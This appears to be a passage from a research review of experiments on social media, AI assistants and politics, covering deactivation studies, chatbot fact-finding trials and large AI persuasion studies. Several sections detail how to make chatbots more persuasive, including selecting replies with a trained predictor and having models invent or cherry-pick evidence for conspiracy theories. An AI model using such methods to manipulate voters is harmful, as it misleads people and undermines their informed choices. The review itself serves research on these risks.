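| *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, three countries 2024 | 2,426 | WhatsApp media, or all but 10 minutes a day, 4 weeks | Recalled fewer rumours and less real news | No change |

The two American experiments found similar falls in affective polarization, though they are often described as contradicting each other. Their estimates, 0.06 SD and 0.03 SD, are close enough that chance could easily explain the gap. They differ only on issue polarization. Allcott and colleagues suggest that Facebook adds little in a presidential election, because people hear so much about politics from other sources, but might add more in a midterm year. The two studies also asked about different issues.

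The Bosnian study measured feelings between ethnic groups a generation after a war. There is no strong reason to expect Facebook to affect those in the same way as feelings between Democrats and Republicans. The Princeton political scientist Andy Guess told Tech Policy Press that the study shows the need to think hard about local context and how groups get along offline.

The results also depend on what people do with the time they free up. In 2020, control-group members spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. Those who left spent roughly 8 more minutes a day on other social apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, 2 more on Instagram and 1 more on news apps. They also reported getting political information slightly less often from television and online news. In 2018, many people who left turned to entertainment. Each experiment therefore compares social media with whatever people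 in that country do instead. Someone who replaced Facebook with a good newspaper would presumably have learned more about the news rather than less.

A much larger experiment could show how much the effects of cutting back on social media depend on the country. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, plan to pay more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to reduce their social media use for two weeks. They will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes toward other groups and well-being, and test whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. *Nature* has agreed in principle to publish the paper whatever the results, even if it finds no effect.

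The researchers are collecting data throughout 2026. They have run pilots with 894 people in three countries but are withholding the results for now because they want to ask academics and the public to predict the outcome. The experiment will average about 350 people per country, so it will be much better at comparing groups of countries than at estimating the effect in any one country.

### Changing the feed instead of leaving it

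Other researchers have let people keep social media but changed what they saw on it. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 election to cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. Participants saw more from the other side and less abusive language, but none of eight measures of political attitudes changed. Further experiments with Meta that removed reshared posts or put the feed in chronological order also had no effect on polarization.

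Outside researchers have since done this without the platform's help, using a browser extension that reorders the feed before the user sees it. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used one on X to push down posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents. After ten days, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other had narrowed by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

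Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried this on a larger scale in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They tested five ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. Some versions promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added stories from reliable news organisations. Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap in warmth narrowed by 1.5 degrees, as people became warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. They knew no more about the news, even in the group that received extra news stories.

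The fall of 0.027 SD from changing the feed is almost the same size as the 0.03 SD that Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook altogether, so the results don't show that changing the feed works and leaving doesn't. The Facebook estimate would also have been significant, just barely, without the correction for testing many outcomes. The two studies built their measures differently, and the extension worked only on computers, not on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Even so, both sets of results are consistent with feeds having a small effect on how Americans feel about the other party.

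### The limit of removing one person at a time

People who left Facebook in these experiments still lived among people who used it. Their friends repeated what they had read there, journalists followed stories that had spread on it, and politicians considered which lines people would share when they wrote speeches. If social media had made the whole country angrier over fifteen years, comparing people who left with people who stayed would not reveal it, because both groups would have been affected.

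Economists call such changes general equilibrium effects, and Allcott and colleagues list them among the main reasons for caution. They could make the overall effect larger or smaller. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because less polarized users would share less polarizing posts and people who write posts for a living would adapt. But if a platform disappeared, its users might move to another one and continue the same arguments there.

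Experiments that remove individuals from a platform also can't detect influence that depends on a few people acting together. Ventura and colleagues warn that their findings don't rule out someone using WhatsApp to organise supporters, and that effects could be largest among the people who are hardest to recruit for a study. If fifty people were persuaded in a group chat to storm a building, this could have serious consequences without changing the average answer in a survey of 773 people.

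The same limit applies to later studies in which researchers paid people to stop using ChatGPT, because the participants still read articles, posts and emails that other people wrote with its help.

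## What happens when AI assistants are taken away or handed out

Between May and July 2026, researchers paid several hundred Americans to go two weeks without ChatGPT or other AI assistants. Those who stopped felt slightly less lonely and saw more of other people, but the researchers did not ask them about politics. The evidence on assistants and political knowledge comes instead from trials that gave people an assistant and a topic to look up. They learned roughly as much as people who used a search engine.

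### Two weeks without ChatGPT

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. All of them had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. As in the Facebook experiment by Allcott and colleagues, every participant abstained for a time. In this study, 306 people, chosen at random, went without AI assistants for 14 days, and the other 319 did so for one day.

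Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which includes conversations on a phone. Among people who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group fully followed the rules, according to these checks and their own reports.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also reported more frequent in-person contact, by 0.18 SD, and more support from friends and family. The evidence that they spent more time socialising is weaker. The average difference over the two weeks was not statistically significant, though the gap grew from day to day. Mood, general well-being and working hours did not change.

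These people had mostly not been using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3% of the conversation topics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant replaces small requests for help that used to bring people together. About 8% of the two-week group wrote that they had asked other people questions they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as when they asked relatives for recipes. But 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

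The surveys covered loneliness, mood, well-being, social life, work and use of AI, but not political outcomes such as knowledge of the news, feelings about the parties, policy preferences or how people meant to vote. If people also took their political questions to relatives and colleagues during those two weeks, their views might have moved in either direction, depending on whom they asked.

### How far to trust the result

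The blocking had gaps. The extension worked only in Chrome, and the account check covered only ChatGPT, so the researchers would not have known about someone using the Gemini app on a phone unless that person admitted it. Blocking the assistants' websites also leaves the AI summaries above search results in place. Those summaries may not matter much in a study of loneliness, but they would matter a lot in a study of political information.

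People in the two-week group got $80 if they complied, and people in the one-day group got $5.71, on top of up to $22.25 for completing surveys. Perhaps as a result, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the effect would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the answers to allow for this and got similar estimates, but reweighting can correct only for differences they measured.

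Participants also knew what they had given up and reported their own loneliness and social contact, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. For example, in the follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment ended, people who had gone without AI for longer said they were using it much less than the other group, but the difference was not significant among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage records. The same survey found that the gap in loneliness had persisted, at 0.16 SD.

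The researchers planned the study to detect effects of 0.3 SD, three times the effect they found on loneliness. Surveying people repeatedly made the estimate more precise than that plan implies, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the drop in loneliness could be close to zero. OpenAI funded the participants' payments through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis, and the result does little to promote its product.

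No published experiment appears to have removed AI assistants and then measured political knowledge or polarization. Studies that do remove them focus on work and thinking. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) collected diaries from ten office workers and other professionals in South Korea during four days without AI assistants. *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, a two-week University of Calgary study, blocks volunteers' access to chatbots for part of that time and tracks their thinking, productivity and stress.

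### Looking up politics with a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute ran some of the trials that gave people an assistant. In one, Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 UK residents to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and others used a search engine. Before and after the research, participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics. The two topics each person had not researched served as a comparison.

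Researching a topic made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less. The improvement was nearly the same with a chatbot as with search, but chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

"Nearly identical" is a little too strong a description of the results. On the statistical model's scale, researching a topic at all had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot rather than search added 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbots could therefore have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues had defined in advance a band of differences too small to matter, and they treat the plausible range covering the whole band as evidence that the two methods match. But the usual test for equivalence requires the range to fit inside the band.

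People's opinions changed as well as their knowledge. Those who researched a topic became more favourable to progressive views on it and less favourable to conservative ones, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. Comparing the two could not reveal a slant they share.

In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a side picked at random. Neither instruction made a detectable difference compared with ordinary GPT-4o. This is weak evidence that a chatbot can't persuade, because when the side is random, shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

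The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". That seems fair for accidental errors by mainstream models. But the trials left out models known for strong political bias, and they used 2024 chatbots without web search. The comparison with search engines has also become harder to interpret, because search engines now often give an AI-written answer first.

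American results are similar. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two nationally representative survey experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ much from Google users in either respect. People who directly engaged with ChatGPT understood the material better than those who used Google, though that may partly reflect who chose to engage.

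One of these trials, Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, tested an AI voter guide in 2024 with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The guide was built on data from Ballotpedia, a non-partisan reference site on American elections. Compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, those who used the guide felt less hostile towards the other party, were more likely to say they would vote, and chose candidates who better matched their policy views. A guide designed to be neutral is close to a best case, so a general-purpose assistant might not have the same effects.

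### Knowing the answer and remembering it

Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, tested voters twice, once with the chatbot available and once without it. In October 2024 they enrolled 1,463 Californians and assigned each to one of three measures on the November ballot, on the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half got the state's official voter guide on a web page. The other half got BallotBot, a chatbot that used the same guide to answer questions. Both groups took a quiz with their source open and earned $0.20 for each correct answer.

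On questions with answers deep in the guide, BallotBot users got 89% right and guide readers 76%. BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be highly certain of a wrong answer. The groups did equally well on basic questions, which people could answer from the first page or two.

About a week later, both groups took another quiz without their source, and each got about 66% right. BallotBot had helped people find answers, but it hadn't left them better informed than the guide had. One likely reason is that many participants had used it to answer the quiz questions for them. Ash and colleagues counted 6,805 exchanges with BallotBot, and users had pasted in a quiz question in more than a third of them. People who went back to BallotBot during the week scored 9 percentage points higher than those who didn't, but they had chosen to go back and were probably more interested to begin with.

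Knowledge that disappears along with the tool can still help someone vote. A voter who fills in a ballot at home can keep the assistant open throughout, much as Adam Johnson went through his with ChatGPT in West Virginia. The first quiz is the more realistic test for that voter. The second is a better guide to how someone will argue about politics at work or react to a false story on the news.

The trial found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, but the estimates for votes are very imprecise because only 218 to 262 people reported a vote on each measure. BallotBot users were 8.6 percentage points more likely to vote yes on rent control, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points less likely to 22 points more likely, which is too wide to rule out a large effect.

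Effects on feelings and trust also seem to fade. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people who talked with chatbots representing the other party felt warmer towards that party straight afterwards, but most of the gain was gone within a week. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave American voters AI-written warnings about election rumours shortly before the 2024 vote. The warnings reduced belief in the rumours and raised confidence in elections, but the gain in confidence had shrunk by mid-November. The election itself took place between the two surveys and may have changed people's minds.

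### Why adding and removing give different answers

A trial that gives people an assistant usually measures the effect of using it for one task, on a topic the researchers choose, and the researchers often pay for right answers. A removal experiment measures the effect of taking an assistant away from people who already use it for many things, most of them unrelated to politics. Removing a chatbot could therefore change nothing even if the chatbot is an excellent way to look up a ballot measure, because hardly anyone in the study would have asked it about one.

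The participants also differ. In the BallotBot trial, 23% had never used AI, so for them the trial measured the effects of a first encounter with it. Zhao and colleagues studied established users, and loneliness fell most among those who had used ChatGPT longest. Two weeks without an assistant may not undo the effects of two years' use on someone's opinions or their habit of checking sources. Removal experiments also miss the people who depend on assistants most if those people would refuse to stop for $40 a week.

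The measured effect of an assistant depends as much on what people use instead as on the assistant itself. ChatGPT did better than no help and about as well as Google. In a removal experiment, participants choose their own replacement, which might be a search engine, a colleague or nothing. This makes the result harder to interpret, but closer to what would happen if an assistant disappeared.

A trial in Benin falls between the two kinds. Eke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, planned to recruit about 3,000 university students around the presidential election of 12 April 2026. Two groups of 1,000 got free access to a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp for about six weeks, to use as they liked, and one of these groups also got a fact-checking chatbot. The third group got neither. The researchers will compare political knowledge, attitudes and votes,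 but they have not posted results. Mobile data is expensive in Benin, so the trial will mostly show what happens when people gain cheap access to information. The effects could be quite different for Americans with several assistants on their phones.

### An experiment that would measure politics

A removal experiment on politics could start from Zhao and colleagues' design and run for the last four to six weeks before an election. The design would need four changes.

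- **Participants:** recruit people who already ask assistants about politics. Pew's figures imply that only about 15% of American chatbot users asked about the 2026 midterms.
- **Blocking:** cover phones as well as browsers, and hide AI summaries in search results. Otherwise many people would replace one AI answer with another.
- **Knowledge:** test people twice, once from memory and once with whatever sources they are still allowed to use. Stray and colleagues have a ready-made quiz. They took five political headlines from the previous two weeks, altered two or three to make them false, and asked people which events had happened. The researchers should hold back the correct answers until the last survey, as they did in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026).
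- **Attitudes:** ask about feelings towards each party, policy views and vote choice, before the experiment, at the end and again some weeks later. The analysis should also separate users of different assistants, in case one leans left and another right.

A variant would block only political questions and leave the assistant available for everything else, much as Ventura and colleagues let people keep their WhatsApp text messages. More people would agree to that, and it would separate the effect of political answers from the effect of seeing friends more often. But software would have to read every question.

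Size is the main obstacle. For two equal groups, the standard formula is:

*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²*

The effect is measured in standard deviations (SD). The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. In *Prompting Democracy*, Galasso and colleagues (2026) used the same assumptions to plan an Italian trial of AI help with writing policy proposals, and calculated that they needed 393 people per group to detect an effect of 0.20 SD.

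The table applies the formula to three effect sizes. The smallest, 0.034 SD, comes from research on everyday use of AI and is about the size of the estimated fall in affective polarization from leaving Facebook. The third column gives the total payment to participants for two weeks at Zhao and colleagues' rates. The last column shows how many people the experiment would need if the analysis adjusted for each person's initial answers, assuming a correlation of 0.8 between first and last answers.

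| Effect to detect | People per group | Payments for both groups | People per group, adjusting for first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 393 | About $51,000 | About 140 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | About $204,000 | About 570 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | About $1.8 million | About 4,900 |

These figures assume that everyone complies and nobody drops out. If assignment raises the share of people who stay off AI by only 80 percentage points, the measured effect shrinks to 80% of its full size, and the study needs about 1.56 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.8²). If a fifth of participants drop out, the number needed rises by another quarter. For an effect of 0.034 SD, this raises the adjusted figure of 4,900 to about 9,500 per group, or 19,000 in all, roughly as many as took part in the 2020 Facebook experiment.

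Recruiting the wrong people would increase the required sample size even more. Suppose losing an assistant changes political attitudes by 0.1 SD, but only among the 15% of users who ask it about elections. The average effect in a sample of ordinary users would then be 0.015 SD. Without any adjustment, the experiment would need about 70,000 people per group if it recruited ordinary users, but 1,570 per group if it recruited only those who ask about elections.

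*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial that would measure the right outcomes but be too small. It would split 600 to 900 people between no provided assistant, an ordinary one and one instructed to present several points of view. With 200 to 300 people per group, the smallest effects it could reliably detect would be about 0.23 to 0.28 SD before any adjustment. Its author also expects some people in the first group to use other AI tools anyway, which would shrink the differences between that group and the other two.

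Finding enough people may be harder than paying them. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to get 625 participants. At that rate, researchers would have to screen about 240,000 people for a study of 19,000, and more if they included only those who ask about politics. Meta solved this problem in 2020 by putting invitations in users' feeds. An AI provider could do the same inside its assistant, but the researchers would depend on the company whose influence they were trying to measure.

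## How far one assigned conversation with an AI moves opinion

About ten minutes of conversation with an AI that argues for one side of a policy issue typically moves people about 10 points towards that side on a 100-point scale. Americans' views of presidential candidates have moved less, and most of the shift disappears within months. In these experiments, researchers chose the topic and usually paid people to take part. The results therefore measure how readily people accept an argument once they are paying attention to it, not how many people would hear it.

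### How the experiments work

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. An AI then tried to persuade them of a stance the researchers had chosen, and afterwards they rated the statement again. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group gave ratings without having a persuasive conversation.

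*effect = average final rating with the AI − average final rating in the control group*

The control group matters because people often answer slightly differently when asked the same question twice. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the AI group ends at 52 and the control group at 42. The AI's effect is the 10-point difference between the groups at the end, not the AI group's full 12-point rise.

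Some studies report the share of people who support a policy instead of the average rating. The two are easy to confuse, but the same change in opinion can produce a much bigger number when a study counts supporters. If 20 people in 100 move from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale and nobody else moves, the average rises by only 2 points, but the share above the midpoint rises by 20 percentage points.

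### Policy issues and candidates

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with an AI moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points across all the versions tested. Some people instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI, which moved opinion by 6 to 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much. Having a conversation therefore added about 3 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that in the United States neither interactive conversations nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The two results may be compatible, since it takes a very large sample to detect a gain of 3 points.

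Changing support for a candidate is a harder test of persuasion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AIs campaign for one side before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that these conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The AI was more persuasive when it talked about policy than about personality, and it persuaded the opposing candidate's supporters more than those who already backed its candidate.

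The effects were larger elsewhere. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* reports a shift of around 10 percentage points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and opinion there shifted by more than 10 points. One likely reason is that Americans had heard about Trump for nine years but had heard little about psychedelics, so a few new considerations counted for more on the ballot measure. This explains the results in Canada and Poland less well, because voters there also knew the main parties. Party loyalties may be harder to shift in the United States.

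### Against campaign ads, debaters and canvassers

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reported two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. The first compared conversations with an AI to real campaign ads. One issue was whether immigrants who are in the country illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A conversation with an AI raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, while a video ad of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the AI shifted opinion by 13.6 points and an ad by about 6. The figure of 6 comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, adjusted for differences between the two samples, because a technical fault left the minimum wage ad blank.

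The AI could also argue at greater length, writing 614 words in the typical conversation, several times as many as a narrator can speak in a one-minute ad. The comparison is still fair for a campaign choosing between the two formats, if it can get voters to sit through the conversation.

Chen and colleagues then tested the leading models of November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who agreed with its position by 19 percentage points, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12. These estimates are too imprecise to reliably rank GPT-5 against Gemini 3, but Claude had the largest effect and Grok the smallest on each of the two issues.

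Human persuaders are a tougher comparison than ads. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations about ten UK policy issues, without telling participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. There were also 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations with the public over their careers. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

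| Human persuader | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions in which debaters practised against the AI, reread their own conversations and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They came back with 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. (The AI's lead over coached debaters comes from a slightly different calculation, so the last row doesn't line up exactly with the others.)

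Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, with a plausible range for the difference from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

Typed chat with strangers suits an AI better than it suits a canvasser. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could use prepared text, as a campaign volunteer might. A friend, a doctor or a local politician could well be more persuasive than anyone in the table, because people already know and trust them.

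### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

The 2025 experiments tested which features affect persuasion. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had given them different post-training, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text and shapes how it behaves.

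Hackenburg and colleagues then tried their own post-training. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. The AI drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for open-source models. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts are too similar for the choice to matter much. Training a model to imitate earlier successful conversations did not help.

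The smallest model in that test, Llama-3.1-8B, can run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues found that choosing replies this way raised the model's effect from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. An operator who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need a large company's model.

The researchers also tested eight different instructions to the AI. The most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they simply told the AI to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that campaigners value, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening carefully and exchanging personal stories), did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

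Personalisation had the smallest effect. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some AIs the participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and in some cases nine further details such as age, gender and party. This added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing it added more than 1 point. The result makes it less likely that a short profile of the kind advertisers buy would make an AI much more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that remembers a year of conversations, which the study did not test. The AIs without a profile could also respond to what people told them during the chat, so the 0.43 points measure only what the profile added.

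### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades mainly by giving people many factual claims. A claim counts as factual if someone could check it, whether or not it is true. In their 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the AI versions tested.

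The slowed-down AI is better evidence because the researchers deliberately changed its output. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Those two ratings fell by nearly twice as much as ratings of how well the AI understood them. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

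If each claim added 0.3 points, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's effect on opinion by 7.5 points, but the reduction was only 4.2. The two sets of experiments used different models, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that later claims in a conversation add less than earlier ones.

One reason for doubt is that slowing the AI down not only reduced the number of claims it made but also shortened its messages, made people wait and made it seem more human. Another is that Chen and colleagues reused the same instruction to concentrate on facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but GPT-5 shifted opinion by 11 percentage points with it and by 20 with a plain instruction to persuade.

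The researchers also had an AI score 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Use of sources, evidence and numbers had almost no relationship with how far people's opinions moved. Calls to action, such as asking someone to phone their representative, had the strongest relationship. But the change in opinion could easily have prompted the call to action, since an AI is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who has already started to agree. The scores also rated how prominent evidence was from 1 to 5, rather than counting claims.

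AI is more persuasive than people in typed conversation, probably in large part because it makes more claims. Its tie with coached debaters is hard to explain otherwise. The number of claims is a less reliable guide to which AI will be most persuasive, or to how to instruct one.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims the persuading AIs made, and it rated 81% as accurate. They had first confirmed that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made an AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. With the facts instruction, 62% of claims by the newer GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive options would move opinion by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who started out opposed. About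 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, well above the usual share.

This doesn't mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of good ones. The researchers tested whether falsehoods were more persuasive by telling one model to make up evidence, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

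False claims seem to work about as well as true ones. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had made things up. If listeners can't tell when a claim is false, accuracy depends on whoever trains and instructs the model.

Lin and colleagues told their AIs to stick to facts, but in all three countries the AIs that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning candidates. Checking individual claims would miss some misleading arguments, because an argument made of accurate claims can mislead by what it leaves out, as Rand points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

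### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned an AI to argue for it or against it. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 12 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 13 when it argued against. A version without OpenAI's safeguards produced similar shifts. These figures compare people's answers before and after the conversation. The study had no control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else.

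The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by less than 5 when it argued in favour. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead. In the rest, it kept roughly two-thirds of its usual effect by choosing true facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out the context, so checking each claim in those conversations would find few errors.

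Newer models differed widely in how they changed belief. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A capable model can therefore resist this kind of misuse, but only if its provider wants it to.

Corrections also worked. After promoting a theory, the AI rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation, and people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. They received the correction within minutes, from the same source, and with a clear statement that it had misled them. Someone who gets a slanted answer from an assistant at home is unlikely to get any of these things.

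Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. The AI had a large effect on these posts when it argued against the theory but little effect when it argued for it, even after changing what people believed. If people behave the same way outside a study, a successful campaign of private persuasion might leave hardly any trace on the public platforms that researchers can watch.

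### Warnings and training

A short warning beforehand makes people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), some of the 3,208 American participants first read a paragraph explaining that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Everyone then talked to an AI instructed to change their view on housing or another political topic. The warning cut the shift in opinion by 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would take did not reduce the shift further.

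The estimate that a warning removes about half of the shift may be too high. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, and when Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, the warning removed about 2 points, or roughly a quarter. The two methods weight topics differently depending on how far people moved on them. Participants also read the warning just before the conversation. A notice that users see every day would probably lose some of its effect, as cookie banners have.

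Training people to resist persuasion takes longer, but the effect might last better. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of an AI model in training, and were then less susceptible to persuasive AI in several realistic scenarios. They also rated their own AI literacy higher, but those ratings did not explain their resistance, so it isn't clear which part of the exercise worked.

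Resistance to persuasion can also keep people from accepting accurate corrections. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view most academic economists hold. People were harder to persuade if they had reason to think ChatGPT was politically biased. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly lower trust in AI generally, but they did not test whether it also made people resist accurate corrections.

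### How long the shift lasts

After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the 2025 experiments, as did about a third of the effect Lin and colleagues measured. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the 2026 experiments after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

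A shift that lasts for months is hard to attribute to people telling researchers what they wanted to hear, but it is small. If the 8% of Americans who used chatbots for election information each had one conversation like these, and every AI argued for the same side, average opinion would move by about 1 point that day and would still be shifted by about 0.15 points most of a year later. A campaign would do better to have the conversation in the last week before a vote, or to have it repeatedly, though none of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

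### From opinions to actions

An AI can also get people to act, at least when the action takes little effort. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AIs ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To count as having signed, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. A conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation about something non-political.

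The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But the results for the facts instruction fit the same pattern, as it was among the best at changing opinions and the worst of the eight at getting signatures. It increased signing by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for an instruction that combined all the strategies.

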